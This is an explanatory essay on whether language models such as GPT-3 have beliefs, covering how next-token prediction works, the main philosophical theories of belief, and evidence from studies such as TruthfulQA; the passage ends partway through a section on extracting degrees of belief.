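# Whether language models such as GPT-3 have beliefs

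## What GPT-3 is and what having a belief would require

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI described in May 2020, is a language model, a program that predicts text. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, ten times as many as any comparable model before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 could answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic, although it was trained only to continue text. A person who does these things has beliefs about the world and about numbers. Whether GPT-3 has any depends partly on how the program works and partly on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about what a belief is.

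### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one to come next. To write, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again, which makes GPT-3 an "autoregressive" language model. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

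$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The equation is an ordinary rule of probability that holds for any sequence of events. The model supplies the factors on the right-hand side.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. For the prompt "The capital of France is", suppose, with invented numbers, that only four tokens could come next: "Paris" with probability 0.70, "a" with 0.15, "Lyon" with 0.10 and "the" with 0.05. If a full stop after "Paris" has a probability of 0.60, the continuation "Paris." has a probability of 0.70 × 0.60, or 0.42.

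Training scores such forecasts against text that already exists. The score is the cross-entropy loss, the average over all $N$ positions of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If the next token in the training text is "Paris" at this point, the loss is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it is "Lyon", the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, not on whether the resulting sentence is true.

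To write text, the program has to choose a token using the list of probabilities. It can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case about one run in ten would continue the example with "Lyon". A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.93 and that of "Lyon" falls to 0.02, while at $T = 2$ "Paris" falls to 0.47 and "Lyon" rises to 0.18. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. So the same model can write "Paris" every time or "Lyon" fairly often, depending on the temperature the user sets. (There are also alternatives to random draws. For multiple-choice questions Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers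 on offer, and for free answers they used beam search, which extends the few most likely continuations in parallel.) Anyone who wants to treat GPT-3's answer as evidence of a belief therefore has to decide what counts as its answer.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains how a language model gets from prompt to prediction, using the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the", which is likely to be followed by the name of a baseball team. The program turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates a token's vector from its current value and the vectors of the tokens before it, so information moves only forward along the text. After the last layer, the program uses the last token's vector to calculate the probability of each possible next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each of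 its vectors contains 12,288 numbers. This internal activity occurs only while the program is processing a text.

GPT-3's parameters stayed fixed once training was over, and nothing a user types changes them. What the user types goes into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time, which for GPT-3 holds 2,048 tokens. Text outside the window has no effect on the output. Information about France can therefore reach the output either from the parameters, as a result of training, or from the text in the window. A prompt that opens a novel in which the government has moved to Lyon could raise the probability of "Lyon" without changing a single parameter. An "instance" here means a model together with one particular text in its context. The question "Does GPT-3 believe that Paris is the capital of France?" can be about an instance, or about the parameters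 and the whole range of texts that they could continue.

### The training text, and what came after 2020

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, in the following mixture:

| Source | Share of training | Size in tokens | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (web pages collected by following links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
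| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (in English) | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They are not proportional to the sizes of the sources, because Brown and colleagues drew more often on text they judged to be of higher quality. Training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The filtering cut 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages according to their similarity to reference collections of good quality. Text can resemble these collections without being accurate, and a collection of this size contains fiction, quarrels and mistakes as well as encyclopedia articles.

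The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with another question, as in a list of quiz questions. The assistants most people know have also been through a further stage of training, called post-training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, ran on a later model, GPT-3.5. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used method of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model is trained on the ratings to predict how good an output is, and those predictions guide changes to the first model's parameters. Raters can reward truthfulness as well as brevity or helpfulness. The assistant still produces text token by token, but its probabilities no longer simply track how text continues in the training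 data. Hofweber and colleagues think this difference matters for whether it can have beliefs. A finding about an assistant of 2026 does not automatically hold for GPT-3, or vice versa.

### Belief and its neighbours

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised 2023) defines it this way, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. The word doesn't imply doubt or reflection. For example, adults believe that they have heads, though they hardly ever think about it.

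People believe propositions, which are roughly what sentences express. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Hofweber and colleagues point out that GPT-3 assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions. In the invented example, the token "a" had a probability of 0.15, and part of that would go to continuations such as "a city on the Seine called Paris". The 0.70 for "Paris" therefore doesn't measure how firmly the model takes Paris to be the capital. Such a measure is called a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that philosophers and economists often explain in terms of betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is.

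On the usual analysis, knowledge is a true belief that is also justified, or that meets some other condition in place of justification. People often believe false things, so a wrong answer from GPT-3 does not show that it has no beliefs. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) chose the word "belief" in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* with this distinction in mind, because they wanted to study a model's beliefs rather than the knowledge people might get out of it.

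People can learn from many things that have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues give the examples of a dictionary and tracks in the snow. A walker can learn from the tracks which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about the animals. GPT-3's parameters carry a great deal of information about France in at least this sense. Belief requires something more, and the accounts below differ on what that is.

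Finally, assertion is an act, and a person can assert something without believing it, as a liar does, or believe something without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong and had good reason both to believe this and to keep quiet. A program's output is even weaker evidence of belief than a person's assertion, because it is not obvious that a program which outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has asserted anything.

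### Belief as an internal representation

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of representationalism. On this view, believing that Paris is the capital of France means having an internal state with that content. The state must be available for reasoning about anything to which it is relevant, and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the view, took these states to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". He argued that they must have parts that can be recombined, because anyone who can think that dogs are dull and cats are splendid can also think that dogs are splendid and cats are dull.

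Fred Dretske, starting from biology, held that a state represents something if it has the function of tracking it. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down towards water with less oxygen, which is safer for them. On his view the magnets represent a direction, but the bacteria have no beliefs, because beliefs require a network of such states, built up partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. Ruth Millikan's account also makes function central.

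On this account, GPT-3 can believe that Paris is the capital only if something inside it represents Paris as the capital and the program uses that representation. Levinstein and Herrmann make this more precise with three conditions adopted from the philosopher Harding. A pattern of activity must carry information about the property in question, the model must use the pattern in doing its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Finding that a pattern correlates with true sentences shows only that the first condition is met. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) later proposed a fuller set of requirements in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

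People keep their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. A man who believes plaid ties are hideous still believes it while he is asleep. In GPT-3, the closest thing to a stored belief would be something about its parameters, and the closest thing to a belief in use would be a pattern in the vectors during one run.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists think that inner workings matter only insofar as they produce the right pattern of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows the appeal of this view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. R. B. Braithwaite and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended the traditional form of the view, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were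 true. *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this is disposed to go to the fridge when they want a beer, to say yes if asked whether there is any, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty.

Dispositions to act usually involve desires as well as beliefs. People who believe it will rain take umbrellas only if they want to stay dry. This makes a dispositional account hard to apply to GPT-3, a text predictor whose desires are at least as obscure as its beliefs. A dispositionalist can put more weight on verbal dispositions. GPT-3 would then need to give the same answer when the question is reworded, draw the obvious consequences, and rely on the answer when another task calls for it.

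Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call a dispositional account "wide" if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise, and "narrow" if it leaves them out. Schwitzgebel's account is wide. On his view, a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case, with only some of the features of a believer.

He does not think that this will stop people from talking about what language models believe, and he has proposed a weaker notion for the purpose. In Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, it has the name "belief*" (with an asterisk) and makes no claim about consciousness. A language model has the belief* that P if:

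- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, in reply to direct questions about P;
- it often outputs P where P bears on something else that it is writing;
- it rarely outputs denials of P or of P's plain consequences, or text that would read as a confession of ignorance;
- it commonly outputs what follows from P and its other beliefs*, or gets into a state that makes this easier later, where the text at hand depends on it;
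- all this stays fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

The conditions are deliberately vague, because the conditions for having a personality trait or a human belief are vague too. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic assistant since replaced by newer models, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time probably had no belief* on the matter, but he thought their answers about the capital of France were steady enough to count as a belief* that it is Paris.

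### Belief as what makes sense of behaviour

Interpretationism also starts from behaviour, but from the standpoint of someone trying to make sense of it. It holds that a system has the beliefs that, together with its desires, best predict and explain what it does. Its two main proponents are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a particular belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can guess at, with the view that it is more like having style or talent. Dennett draws on both, holding that the patterns in behaviour are real but can be seen only by someone who looks for beliefs and desires.

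Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer can use the laws of physics, for example to predict a diver's path through the air. An observer can also use what the thing is built to do, for example to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Finally, an observer can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. If a neighbour boards up her windows, buys provisions and makes a string of phone calls, her behaviour is hard to understand until we suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to fit patterns like this one.

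A thermostat is the simplest case. One can say that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. Hase and colleagues cite Dennett for the claim that even thermostats have beliefs. If they do, those beliefs have very little content, since a thermostat has no notion of a boiler or a room and would work just as well attached to a refrigerator. Dennett argues that more ways of sensing and acting would tie its states more closely to one particular setting, so there is no sharp break between thermostats and people.

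Many readers take the thermostat as a reason to require more for belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that, for interpretationists like Dennett, talk of beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Jonathan Bennett has a related "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sensory cues. No single chemical mechanism covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" does. In a thermostat, one mechanism accounts for all its behaviour, so talk of wanting and thinking adds nothing.

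For GPT-3, an interpretationist compares two descriptions. In the first, the program continues text much as text on the web continues. In the second, it has beliefs, and some aims to go with them. If the second description predicts GPT-3's output better, or as well and more simply, an interpretationist has reason to call GPT-3 a believer. Davidson's version is harder to meet. He imagined an interpreter faced with a wholly unknown language, who has to work out what the speaker means and believes at the same time, by watching the speaker in its surroundings. GPT-3 has only text, and no surroundings in which an interpreter could watch it. Davidson also held that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must grasp that beliefs can be false. He and Dennett agreed, though, that an interpretation that includes a belief and one that leaves it out may sometimes fit equally well, and that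 there may then be no fact about which is right.

### Why the verdicts differ

Two programs could give the same output for every possible prompt but work differently inside. One has an internal state representing that Paris is the capital of France, and uses it wherever it is relevant. The other looks up every reply in an impossibly large table. Anyone who judges by outward behaviour alone must credit both with the belief or neither. Schwitzgebel accepts that, on purely behavioural views, a figure of solid balsa wood would be a believer if it could somehow act exactly like one. A representationalist, however, can credit the first program with a belief and deny it to the second. The two views can also disagree about a model that contains a usable representation of a fact but gives answers that change with every rewording. A representationalist might credit that model with the belief, while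 a dispositionalist would hesitate to do so.

Other disagreements divide philosophers who hold the same account of belief. Dispositionalists who require bodily action in a shared world must say that no text-only program could believe anything, while those who think verbal behaviour is enough can treat the question as one for testing. Some philosophers require consciousness. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, include both representationalists (Fodor) and interpretationists (Dennett).

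The choice of account also determines what would count as evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations and dispositions to act separately. An experimenter can study the first by searching a model's vectors for a state with the right content, and the second by asking the model the same question in twenty wordings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes the interpretationist approach and asks whether a single underlying belief state would let an observer predict a model's various outputs. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

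Hase and colleagues use a definition by the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, who describe a belief as a state that carries information without being tied to any one motive. It should combine with other such states and have some internal structure, and the system that has it should respond to new information and show some logical consistency. All of these properties come in degrees, so the answer doesn't have to be a plain yes or no for GPT-3. Hase and colleagues warn that if the standard is too strict, much of what people sincerely tell one another would not count as belief.

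## What training to predict text implies about belief

GPT-3 was trained only to assign a high probability to whichever token came next in text that people had written. Some philosophers and linguists conclude from this alone that the program has no beliefs. Others reply that a program might need beliefs to predict text well. Arithmetic partly determines what a perfect predictor would do, and this bears on both positions.

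### Matching the frequencies of the text

Suppose that the words "The Earth is" occur 100 times in a corpus, 90 times before "round" and 10 times before "flat". A model that gives "round" the probability $q$ and "flat" the rest has an average loss at these positions of

$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln (1-q)$$

The average loss is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $q = 0.9$. It rises to 0.47 at $q = 0.99$, because each of the ten cases of "flat" then has a loss of 4.6. The average loss is lowest at exactly $q = 0.9$, the frequency of "round" in the corpus.

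The same holds for any context $c$. If $p(t \mid c)$ is the share of cases in which token $t$ follows $c$ in the corpus, and $q(t \mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives it, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_t p(t \mid c) \log q(t \mid c) = -\sum_t p(t \mid c) \log p(t \mid c) + \sum_t p(t \mid c) \log \frac{p(t \mid c)}{q(t \mid c)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when $q$ matches $p$ for every token. A model that minimises its loss therefore reproduces the conditional frequencies of its corpus. A model that gave "round" a probability of 1 would be right about the planet's shape but would have an infinite loss on the ten sentences that call it flat.

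GPT-3 only approximates this ideal. Most prompts of more than a few words never occur in the training text, so GPT-3 has no frequency to copy and it has to extend patterns from similar passages. The arithmetic determines what the best predictions are, but not how a program arrives at them.

### One model, many authors

The people who wrote the training text disagree with one another. Let $a$ stand for an author, or for a kind of author. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of a given next token is an average over everyone who might have written the prompt:

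$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_a P(a \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{next} \mid a, \text{prompt})$$

The weights come from Bayes' rule. An author gets more weight the more text that author produces and the more likely that author was to write this particular prompt:

$$P(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P(a)\,P(\text{prompt} \mid a)}{\sum_b P(b)\,P(\text{prompt} \mid b)}$$

These formulas describe the corpus, so a model that matched the corpus perfectly would produce the same numbers whether or not anything inside the model corresponded to a list of authors.

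Suppose, with invented numbers, that science writers produce 95% of the text about the shape of the Earth and flat-earthers produce 5%. After "The Earth is", science writers put "round" 98% of the time. They put "flat" the other 2%, when describing what others think. Flat-earthers do the reverse. If "The Earth is" is equally common in both groups' text, the probability that "round" comes next is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.93.

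Adding the sentence "NASA has lied to us for sixty years" before the prompt changes the prediction. If one flat-earth text in 100 opens this way, and one science text in 10,000, the weight on the flat-earthers rises from 0.05 to 0.84, and the probability of "round" drops to 0.16 × 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.02, or about 0.17. Even the original 0.93 is hard to read as a degree of belief, because every author in the example is sure of the answer and the number mostly reflects how many authors are on each side.

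*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* (2020), a post by skybrian on the online forum LessWrong, compares GPT-3 to a library. A library can hold two books that contradict each other without anything having gone wrong, because it only stores them. Asking what a library believes is a category error, and "everything" would be as good an answer as "nothing". On this view, GPT-3 handles contradictions in its training text in two ways. If the conflicting texts differ in style, as school science books and flat-earth rants do, the style of the prompt determines which side GPT-3 follows. If nothing in the prompt favors either side, GPT-3 picks at random. For example, if its training text contained two equally popular versions of the poem "Jabberwocky" that began alike and then diverged, it would probably write one version on some runs and the other on the rest.

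Skybrian contrasts GPT-3 with Wikipedia, whose contributors respond to a contradiction with research and argument, or else record that experts disagree. Nobody would accept an encyclopedia that showed one version of an article to 40% of readers and a different one to the rest. Commenters on the post objected that people are no better. One wrote that a person who didn't know which of two number systems was in use would also have to guess, and another that most people never notice their own contradictions. The reply was that a confused person can notice the confusion and ask. That is a fair distinction, but the difference is one of degree, and it concerns GPT-3's behaviour rather than its training. Another commenter pointed out that nobody should be confident that GPT-3 changes its views to match the author it imitates until somebody has tested this.

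The library comparison also leaves out that GPT-3 writes sentences nobody has written before. Something in the program has to determine what those sentences will be.

### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

A model of many authors can also contradict itself in ways that none of them does. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, take this point from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into a collective one. Imagine three authors who write equally often about the heights of three tennis players:

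| | Order, tallest first | Ann taller than Bea? | Bea taller than Cleo? | Cleo taller than Ann? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Ann, Bea, Cleo | yes | yes | no |
| Author 2 | Bea, Cleo, Ann | no | yes | yes |
| Author 3 | Cleo, Ann, Bea | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | impossible | yes | yes | yes |

Each author is consistent, but the majority's three answers about height can't all be true. A model that matched the frequencies would give "yes" a probability of 2/3 on each question and, at a temperature near zero, would answer "yes" to all three. This inconsistency requires at least three sentences, since a majority can't accept both a sentence and its negation.

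Someone who thought the three orders equally likely could coherently have a degree of belief of 2/3 in each statement. The contradiction comes from settling each question separately. The mixture formula avoids this contradiction within one continuous text. Once the text contains "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Cleo", only Author 1 could have written it, so the model would go on to make Ann taller than Cleo. A perfect imitator of consistent people could therefore be consistent within a text and inconsistent across separate prompts.

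Betz and Richardson tested whether neural networks really combine opinions in this way. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items, and each society wrote 101,000 texts in an artificial language with only two relation words. The experimenters trained a new model on each society's texts. They then hid the relation word in a sentence and took the model's probability for the missing word as its degree of belief. Where most authors had a view they could express, this number was close to the share of authors on that side. Where few had, the match was much worse. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints that rankings must obey, and the models' violations tended to rise with those in the votes of their societies, with a correlation of 0.54. (The test for a violation comes from fuzzy logic and is stricter than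 probability theory. The three values of 2/3 in the example would fail it.)

Violations became less frequent when each model trained on short texts it had written, starting from its own strongest opinions. In one group of societies, the rate fell from roughly 15% to less than 4%, with no new information from outside.

The experiment shows that training on consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model. Betz and Richardson leave open whether this explains GPT-3's contradictions, since their language was tiny and their models had a different design from GPT-3. One of their examples suggests that it can't be the only cause. A model called XLM-RoBERTa put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. Few writers disagree about where these cities are, so the model had probably just failed to learn their locations.

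### The case against belief

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system can learn what language means from its form alone. Cappelen and Dever, who reject the argument, describe its best-known illustration in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). An octopus listens in on two English speakers who communicate through an underwater cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can accurately predict how one speaker will respond to the other. It has never seen the things they talk about, and could not pick out the object a word refers to if shown several. Bender and Koller hold that a language model is in the same position. On a representational account, their conclusion about meaning also applies to belief. If nothing connects the model's use of "Paris" to the city, no state inside it can have the content that Paris is the capital of France.

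Bender and three co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" in a 2021 paper. Levinstein and Herrmann quote their argument that a language model's text does not rest on any intent to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a related argument that, because the program learns to predict tokens throughout training, any implicit beliefs it had would be about the correlations between tokens in its training data.

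The argument that bears most directly on belief comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). It distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, which only produces probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that contains it, such as a chatbot. Suppose someone gives the bare-bones model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, they have really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing, rather than a question about the Moon. The model does the same thing when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire". The difference between a fact about the real world, a fact within a novel and a line from a nursery rhyme matters only to the people who read the continuations.

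Murray Shanahan's "Talking About Large Language Models" concedes that one might say the model "knows" which words follow which. But he argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, then knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would be knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense. In his view, the model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

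The chatbot as a whole could in principle have beliefs, but Shanahan thinks a simple one does not. He holds that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in light of evidence from the world. The question-answering program in his example cannot check a doubtful answer by going to look, consulting a book or arguing with a friend, as a person can.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects critics' frequent reading of the earlier "Talking About Large Language Models" as saying that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so cannot believe anything. Shanahan follows the later Wittgenstein in asking how people should use a word, and he claims that "belief" applies to these systems only with caveats. The word was originally used for situations like that of someone who walks over to a pot, looks inside, finds it empty and acts differently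 as a result. It needs less qualification as a system gains vision, the ability to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a body. By this measure, a 2026 assistant that searches the web and runs programs is much closer to having beliefs than the GPT-3 of 2020, which could do neither.

### Whether good prediction could require beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann think that the sceptics move too quickly from what a system is for to how it works. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. In decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, an agent combines beliefs about what is likely with desires about outcomes, and values the beliefs only for the outcomes they help to bring about. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might help a language model predict tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore reject Shanahan's claim that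 the model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of what it predicts.

Arithmetic shows how training to predict text could favor true answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3 answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Few people have ever written out that calculation, so a model has few examples to copy, but those who do mostly get it right. The best way to predict what they write is to do the multiplication, so the true answer also gives lower loss. GPT-3's answer was both false and a poor prediction of what people would write.

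Predicting text accurately sometimes means predicting false statements. To predict what flat-earthers write about the shape of the Earth, a program needs to keep track of what they think. It could do this with a single picture of the real world and a record of who gets it wrong, or with a separate set of habits for each kind of writer and no view of its own. Levinstein and Herrmann allow for both possibilities. They cite models from biology and philosophy in which an agent gains nothing by forming beliefs, or even does worse, and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also admit that they have not fully answered the worry about world models. A sceptic could accept that the program tracks something useful but deny that what it tracks can be true or false.

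The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much stronger claim, which they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They start from something they think anyone can observe: ChatGPT understands a question like "What is the capital of France?" and answers it correctly. They then argue from ordinary connections between mental states. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. On their view, answering is also an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

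Cappelen and Dever call the inference from "it predicts text" to "it is just a text predictor" the "Just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could add the premise that prediction explains everything the program does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has conceded that the program does both, and if it excludes them, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

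One reply to the octopus thought experiment appeals to externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on its history and on other speakers. A person can talk about Plato, or about a mountain range in China they have never visited, without being able to recognize either. People in contact with the world wrote ChatGPT's training text, and on this view its words inherit that connection. This seems a good answer to the demand that a speaker be able to point to the object. It removes one obstacle to belief, but inherited reference isn't enough, because a printed encyclopedia also inherits its reference from the people who wrote it, and nobody thinks it has beliefs.

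The weakest step in Cappelen and Dever's argument is the inference that a model knows things because it answers questions. Hofweber and colleagues use the examples of a dictionary and tracks in the snow to show that people can get knowledge from things that have none. Cappelen and Dever reply that the connections in their argument provide evidence rather than proof. Someone who finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is right to suspect him, even though he could be innocent. They add that people are excellent at telling things with minds from things without. But people have shown this skill with humans, animals and objects, none of which had trained on a large share of everything humans have written, so it is unclear whether the skill extends to language models. The observation that models answer questions also fits GPT-3 less well than ChatGPT, since a base model like GPT-3 may respond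 to a question with more questions.

### Imitation against truth

On most questions, a program that imitates people and one that aims at the truth would give the same answer. Lin and colleagues built their test, TruthfulQA, from questions on which the two should differ. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and some people answer each one wrongly because of a popular misconception. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the training text. Minimising the loss in training makes such answers more likely, so a better predictor should give more of them.

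Human judges counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful. The judges therefore also recorded whether an answer was informative.

| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, best prompt) | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes for each.

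Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of open models similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the full-sized one answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Small models did better partly because their answers were less informative, and uninformative answers are rarely false. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers were not possible. They did better on control questions that had the same form but no misconception behind them, which suggests that the wording of the original questions did not cause their worse results.

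The test was designed to include questions GPT-3 would get wrong, so the model's score of 58% doesn't measure how often it was wrong in general. Lin and colleagues dropped questions that the full-sized model consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without trying them on it.

The result is evidence against the idea that predicting text is enough to make a program aim at the truth. It does not show that GPT-3 had no beliefs, because a person who gives the same answers has false beliefs. But GPT-3's truthfulness changed considerably when instructions encouraged true or false answers, which is harder to reconcile with the comparison to a person. Someone who believes that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck does not stop believing it when asked for careful answers. The mixture formula predicts the change in GPT-3's answers, since a different opening makes different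 authors likely.

By 2022 Lin and colleagues had added results for several later models, including WebGPT, which could search the web, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Each new method raised the score, but the best model still scored far below the human participant. These results are too old to describe the assistants of 2026. A high score today would also be harder to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and a newer model may have trained on them.

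### Training a model towards truth

Lin and colleagues concluded that training models to do something other than imitate text was a more promising way to make them truthful than making them larger. Hofweber and colleagues argue that such training can also determine whether a model has beliefs at all. They start from the idea that a belief, unlike an imagining, is supposed to be true. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant isn't making a mistake just because the imagining is false, but if they believe it, the belief is defective for that reason alone, however much confidence it gives them in the kitchen.

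Hofweber and colleagues argue that the internal states of a base model are supposed only to help match the probabilities of the training text. They grant that the model may build a picture of the world for this purpose, and that the picture may be accurate. But if a false and simpler picture predicted the text better, a model that used it would be doing its job perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann use the investor example to show that tracking the truth can be useful. Hofweber and colleagues reply that being useful for prediction does not make truth the standard by which a state succeeds or fails. On their view, the GPT-3 of 2020 had no beliefs.

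Cappelen and Dever give the opposite account of the same training. They argue that millions of people wrote the text intending to say something true, that this produced a largely true corpus, and that training on it produced a program that aims at truth. They compare this to evolution, which gave the heart the function of pumping blood by keeping the hearts that pumped well. The comparison seems to favour the other side, because training kept the parameters that predicted the text well, including the false parts. Hofweber and colleagues say that a corpus that merely happens to be mostly true is not enough, though one selected for its truth might be.

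Post-training can supply the standard of truth that text prediction lacks, because human raters can reward truthful answers. Training then keeps parameters partly because they lead to true statements, and the internal states that produce those statements can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have a similar effect, by making a model's states respond to what is in front of it. They acknowledge that raters can only reward what they themselves think is true.

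Whether a model ought to be consistent depends on whether its goal is truth or matching text. A toaster can't be irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. People should avoid contradictions because they are trying to represent a world that contains none. A base model is trained to match text that is full of contradictions, so contradicting itself is not a mistake. Once a model has truth as a goal, the norms of rationality apply to it as they do to people.

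They apply to degrees of belief too. To get these from a model, Hofweber and colleagues ask it "Is it the case that $p$?" and compare the total probability of all the ways of saying yes, $as(p)$, with that of all the ways of saying no, $ds(p)$:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

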